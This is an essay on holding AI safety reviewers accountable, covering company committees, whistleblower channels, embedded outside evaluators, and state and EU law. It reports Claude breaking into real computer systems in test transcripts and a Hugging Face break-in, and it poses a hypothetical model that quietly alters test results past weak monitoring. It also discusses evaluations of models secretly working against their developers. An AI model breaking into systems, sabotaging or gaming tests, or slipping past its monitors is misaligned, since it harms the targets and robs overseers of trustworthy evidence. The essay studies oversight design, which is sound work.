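Even a restrained resignation can be useful. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior OpenAI employee, left in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she expressed deep respect for Altman but said that domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI answered that the agreement ruled out both. Because she objected to the process rather than the people, she gave others something specific to ask about.

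The people who leave are usually the ones most willing to object. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Their successors may be just as capable, but they have joined a company whose critics keep leaving, and they have to learn its systems from the beginning.

One departure can change the result of a committee's vote. Suppose nine members vote on a risky model launch, five want to stop it, and stopping it takes a majority. If one of the five resigns in protest the day before, the vote ties four to four and the launch goes ahead.

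A reviewer who can still block a decision should therefore normally stay and use that power. They can vote no, put their reasons in writing and appeal before they consider leaving. Christiano made a similar choice when he joined OpenAI's committee while believing that the industry was not on track. But a respected member's presence also makes the committee look more effective than it may be. It would help if Christiano had decided in advance what would make him leave, such as the company refusing to give the committee a test result it had asked for.

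Resigning makes more sense once executives have stopped listening, especially if the reviewer can describe exactly what went wrong. Companies could make this easier by letting departing reviewers publish a statement and removing only trade secrets and dangerous details from it. The board could also interview each departing reviewer without executives present.

Board members have more influence when they resign together than when they resign alone. When nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned at once, the company could no longer cite the board as evidence that it was being careful. If only two had left, Axon could probably have filled their seats and carried on. Even so, Axon later set up a new advisory council, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a maker of small drones for police and soldiers. The purchase was separate from the Taser drone project, but the members who had opposed that project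 were no longer there to ask what Axon planned to do with Sky-Hero's drones.

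## To whom a review body answers

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed could write to its Safety and Security Committee, but they had no way to make it reply. A body that can delay a launch has power over the company and its customers, and over everyone else if it approves an unsafe model. Someone should be able to make its members explain how they use that power.

In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published what has become a standard definition of accountability. Under it, an actor is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament or a manager, and the consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity.

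Accountability differs from transparency, control and independence. A company that puts a 200-page safety report on its website is being transparent, but it isn't accountable to readers who can't ask what it left out. A chief executive who orders reviewers to approve a model controls them without asking them to account for anything. Reviewers can also be largely free from pressure, and so independent, while answering to nobody, which was nearly true of Ireland's book censors.

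### Can reviewers be accountable and independent?

The main objection to accountability is that any forum strong enough to punish reviewers can also pressure them. If OpenAI's executives could dismiss committee members for poor judgement, members would soon learn that they risked dismissal by delaying a profitable launch but not by approving it. A forum that could only send an annual letter would do less harm but also very little good.

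The usual reply is that reviewers can answer for how they decided without taking orders on what to decide. Judges work roughly like this. They give reasons and a higher court can correct them, but in most democracies the government can't sack them over an unpopular acquittal. A forum for safety reviewers couldn't tell them to release a model, but it could ask whether they had read the test results, declared any shares they hold in the company, applied the company's written limits and addressed the best objection to their decision.

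Some evidence supports this distinction. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves. People who knew what their audience wanted tended to move towards that view. They thought more self-critically when they didn't know the audience's opinion, and when the audience was well informed and cared more about how they had decided than what they had decided. Laboratory experiments with low stakes are only a rough guide to a committee in launch week, but they suggest that a chief executive who has already announced a launch date is a bad person for a reviewer to answer to.

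Procedure and outcome are hard to separate in practice. Nearly every long decision contains some slip, so an executive who dislikes the outcome can usually find a procedural reason to complain. It would help if someone with no stake in the launches randomly picked decisions for the forum to examine, so that it didn't see only the ones that angered executives.

The forum should judge reviewers on their results as well as their procedure. Reviewers who read every file and wrote careful reasons but blocked forty harmless models in a row would need replacing. The forum should judge results after the fact and over many decisions, using evidence such as whether reviewers caught planted flaws and how accurate their forecasts were. A single, non-renewable term would also stop reviewers from wondering how each vote affected their chances of reappointment.

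About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The check covers compliance, "not substantive outcomes". In its 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted to faults that such a check might find. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second fault is much more serious, because a test that underrates a model can lead to a false pass. A checker who looks only at procedure could easily treat both as equally serious.

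### Boards and trusts

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, can have outsiders check the executives' risk assessments. If the trust asks for an outside review of a Risk Report, the company must arrange one with reviewers the trust approves. The reviewers must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, or be related to or live with anyone there. The company is also supposed to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI companies.

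These reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, redacted only where the law requires it or to protect the company's legal rights. The company asks them to publish comments within 30 days, and they may criticise its conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The trust can ask for a private review instead, in which case the public may learn nothing.

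This gives the trust a good way to question the executives and judge their answers, but the trust gets the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report, which would make a critical review much harder to ignore.

The trust also has to know when to ask. Its regular briefings come from the company, so they will probably leave out any problem the executives have missed. The trust also receives the staff's comments on the draft report, which may be more useful. If an engineer has written that the monitoring tests are too easy, the trustees can ask the outside reviewers to look at that.

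OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee answers to the nonprofit's board. Bret Taylor chairs both that board and the company that sells the models, so he would run the meeting if the other directors wanted to ask why the committee had delayed a model. He might be scrupulously fair, but it would be better if the person running that meeting didn't also chair the company.

Nearly a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain reported "some limited evidence" that the nonprofit was trying to carry out its oversight role. The strongest evidence was Kolter's testimony about delayed models. While he testified, a court could demand an explanation from the committee, but only because Elon Musk had sued the company.

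### Staff who can read the full report

Anthropic shares each final Risk Report, without redactions, with at least 200 employees. All staff with regular clearance get a version with very few redactions. Some of these readers will know far more than a regulator about the models and the tests. They can also compare the full report with the public one, and Anthropic expects them to speak up if the public version omits something an outside researcher would need.

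If each of 200 readers had just a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a serious omission, and they acted independently, at least one would report it about 87% of the time. But colleagues don't act independently. They may all stay silent because each assumes somebody else has complained, or because they all own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously or by name. Reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to other recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board on such reports every quarter. It must tell the board promptly if it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk. In early 2026 it also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something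 might be a violation.

The Responsible Scaling Policy requires that at least one board member receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is sensible, because the officer otherwise handles complaints about decisions they helped make. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares those decisions, so an executive who receives one may have to investigate their own boss.

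The channel is also for violations of the policy, so an employee who believes a launch follows every rule but is still unwise has to persuade colleagues through ordinary argument. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, so an employee who fails to persuade them can leave and describe the disagreement publicly.

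OpenAI treats "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category of staff complaint, which includes violations of the Preparedness Framework and gaps in testing. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, welcomed this and the compliance team's larger role, because it had worried about conflicts of interest in the legal team. Subject experts and senior leaders review these complaints, but AIWI couldn't tell whether the experts would come from inside or outside the company. The complaints might also reach the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee this, which gives little assurance to someone about to accuse a senior leader.

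### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, after most of the important decisions had been made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and habits as on the model, and testers can't assess monitoring or habits by questioning a finished chatbot.

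In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

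Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but the examiners have more power because a bank can't dismiss them and their agency can punish the bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit.

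Gyges is right about the authority, but an outsider with no power to give orders can still change what a company discovers. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. Having to show transcripts to METR was enough to make Anthropic look again, before METR had read the ones that contained the fourth case.

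OpenAI's version is more limited. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
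| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full findings. The committee badly needs evidence that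 the company's executives haven't prepared, and this arrangement provides some.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the program's narrow scope and pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

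The approval rule could do more damage than the missing Slack account. An employee who has noticed something wrong may not want the company to know about the conversation, especially after it dismissed the researcher who had been METR's contact. Even when employees talk, Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the conditions of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

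Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run one, and thinks the partners are credible. But the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise, and Goodfire's part looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work. That seems a fair reading. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a supplier than to a forum.

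Each of these assessors needs the company's permission to assess it again. If an organisation publishes a harsh report this year, the company may offer it a narrower agreement next year or choose a friendlier organisation instead. This can soften reports even when the researchers are honest, because they may sometimes choose the milder of two reasonable wordings.

### What METR concluded, and what it couldn't print

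METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what outside assessors can do. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic was expected to correct the public version of the report after the review.

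In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misbehaviour was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

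A headline reporting that METR had agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate, but it would have left out that this kind of agreement won't last long. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much damage, the argument for safety gets weaker as models become more capable, and the company will need the safeguards that METR found least convincing.

METR's October review was fairly light, relying solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. To Anthropic's credit, it didn't redact anything, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. But readers can't know how often a veto has kept other reviews from being published.

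METR had much better access for its next two publications, on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models of July 15 might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Executives have a reason to be optimistic about such questions, so an outside opinion is valuable. But this one came 113 days after July 15, and METR could do nothing more than publish it.

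The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, which covers far more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

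Anthropic said it aimed to remove details that could speed up other AI developers. That is a safety reason if faster competitors make the world more dangerous, but a company would also want to remove such details for commercial reasons, and nobody outside the company can tell the two motives apart.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks outsiders shouldn't have to trust METR's judgement on hard scientific questions. If assessors publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, so companies can choose the friendly kind without being found out. Published evidence also lets competitors copy safety methods that work.

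Some redactions are unavoidable, but someone besides the company and its chosen assessor should see the redacted material. Anthropic's policy requires something similar for outside reviews of Risk Reports, in which reviewers must consider whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they affect any disagreement. A regulator could choose a second assessor, with the same access as the first, to do this for METR's reports too. The second assessor would need only a few days, because judging whether the redactions are fair is a much narrower task than judging whether the models are safe.

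Publication delays raise a similar problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that executives ignored a warning, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

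### What companies owe the state

OpenAI has to explain itself to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Christiano's appointment seems to meet their demand for a second nonprofit-only director, and the agreements also provide for an annual public report and regular meetings. The meetings are private, so outsiders will learn about them only if one side discloses what happened. Publication of the annual report should be the easiest duty to check, but the report's value depends on whether it covers matters like the committee's delays.

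The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreements, which makes them the strongest body OpenAI answers to. Their weakness is a lack of technical expertise. A state lawyer can tell whether a director sits on two boards, but would need help to judge whether a cyberattack test was too easy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires all the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A company may redact its published documents, but it must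 describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, might count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

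New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The office may matter more than the fines, because it could build up a staff whose job is to read these reports.

The European Union has more power over AI companies. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, is a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on sale, and they usually need independent outside evaluators to help assess the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for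 the company in the example above. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

These laws hold the company responsible for its models but let it decide what role its reviewers play. California's law requires the framework to describe internal governance, and the EU code calls for companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risk. None of the three laws gives outsiders the right to ask a review body why it approved one model and stopped another.

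### A harmless model that stays on the shelf

Suppose OpenAI's committee halts a model for three months because a test suggested it could help someone make a virus more contagious. The test was faulty because it gave credit for steps that don't work in a laboratory. Meanwhile, hospitals go without a tool that would help them diagnose rare diseases.

The biologists who ran the test might discover the mistake within weeks, and the executives would want to hear about it. Almost nobody outside the company would find out. The assessors in the current pilot are looking at alignment, not biology. Transluce couldn't publish results on the model anyway, because a model the committee has stopped is still internal. Transluce's full findings would go to the committee that made the mistake. The attorneys general might hear about the delay at a meeting but would have little reason to object to caution.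 The hospitals wouldn't know the model existed.

OpenAI's executives could bring the committee better evidence, and the committee could change its mind. The nonprofit's board could eventually replace the members. In practice, the company's wish to sell the model would probably do the most to get a wrongly blocked model released. That gives a valuable product some protection, but it won't help a researcher whose paper the reviewers have wrongly held back, or the users of a cheap model that was never going to make much money.

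The committee could make such mistakes easier to find by publishing a summary of its delays each year and letting an outside specialist examine the longest ones in full. This would come too late to help the hospitals, but a committee that had to report four long delays and no discoveries would be expected to explain them.

### A dangerous model that gets through

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer let a new model work on the company's training code with little supervision. They believe the monitoring software would catch any sabotage, but it misses cases where the model quietly changes test results.

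More people are looking for this kind of mistake. An engineer might notice that the results are inconsistent, and METR's six researchers might find the gap in the monitoring. If nobody catches it, the model could go on affecting its successors for months, and later evidence might be wrong because the model had altered it.

| Who | How they might find out | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers | See odd results in their own work | Complain internally or to the authorities |
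| METR | Tests the monitoring | Publish, with redactions; can't stop the model |
| The board | Staff complaints, briefings, Risk Reports | Overrule or replace the executives |
| The trust | Briefings, Risk Reports | Request an outside review; replace directors over time |
| California | Incident reports, quarterly summaries, whistleblowers | Seek fines if the company broke its framework or misled the public |
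| European Commission | Safety reports, serious incident reports | Demand information, impose fines, restrict models on the EU market |

METR's researchers might know about the problem within a week, but they could only write about it. California's attorney general could sue the company, but might first learn of the problem from a newspaper. An honest misjudgement that broke no rule in the framework might not even be illegal. The European Commission has less power over a model that never leaves the company. Only the board could act within days, and somebody would have to tell it about the problem first.

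The most useful change would be to let the people who see a problem report it directly to the people who can stop it. Anthropic could let METR's researchers send a written warning to the board and the trust. The company would then have to keep the model away from its training code until the directors replied in writing, perhaps within five days. Executives would still make ordinary decisions, and METR would have no permanent veto, because the directors could reject a weak warning in an afternoon.

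METR might send too many warnings, or hesitate to send any for fear that Anthropic would end the arrangement. To reduce the risk of hesitation, Anthropic could agree to a two-year term that only the trust could end early. Anthropic could also let METR publish how many warnings it had sent and how long the directors had taken to answer each one.
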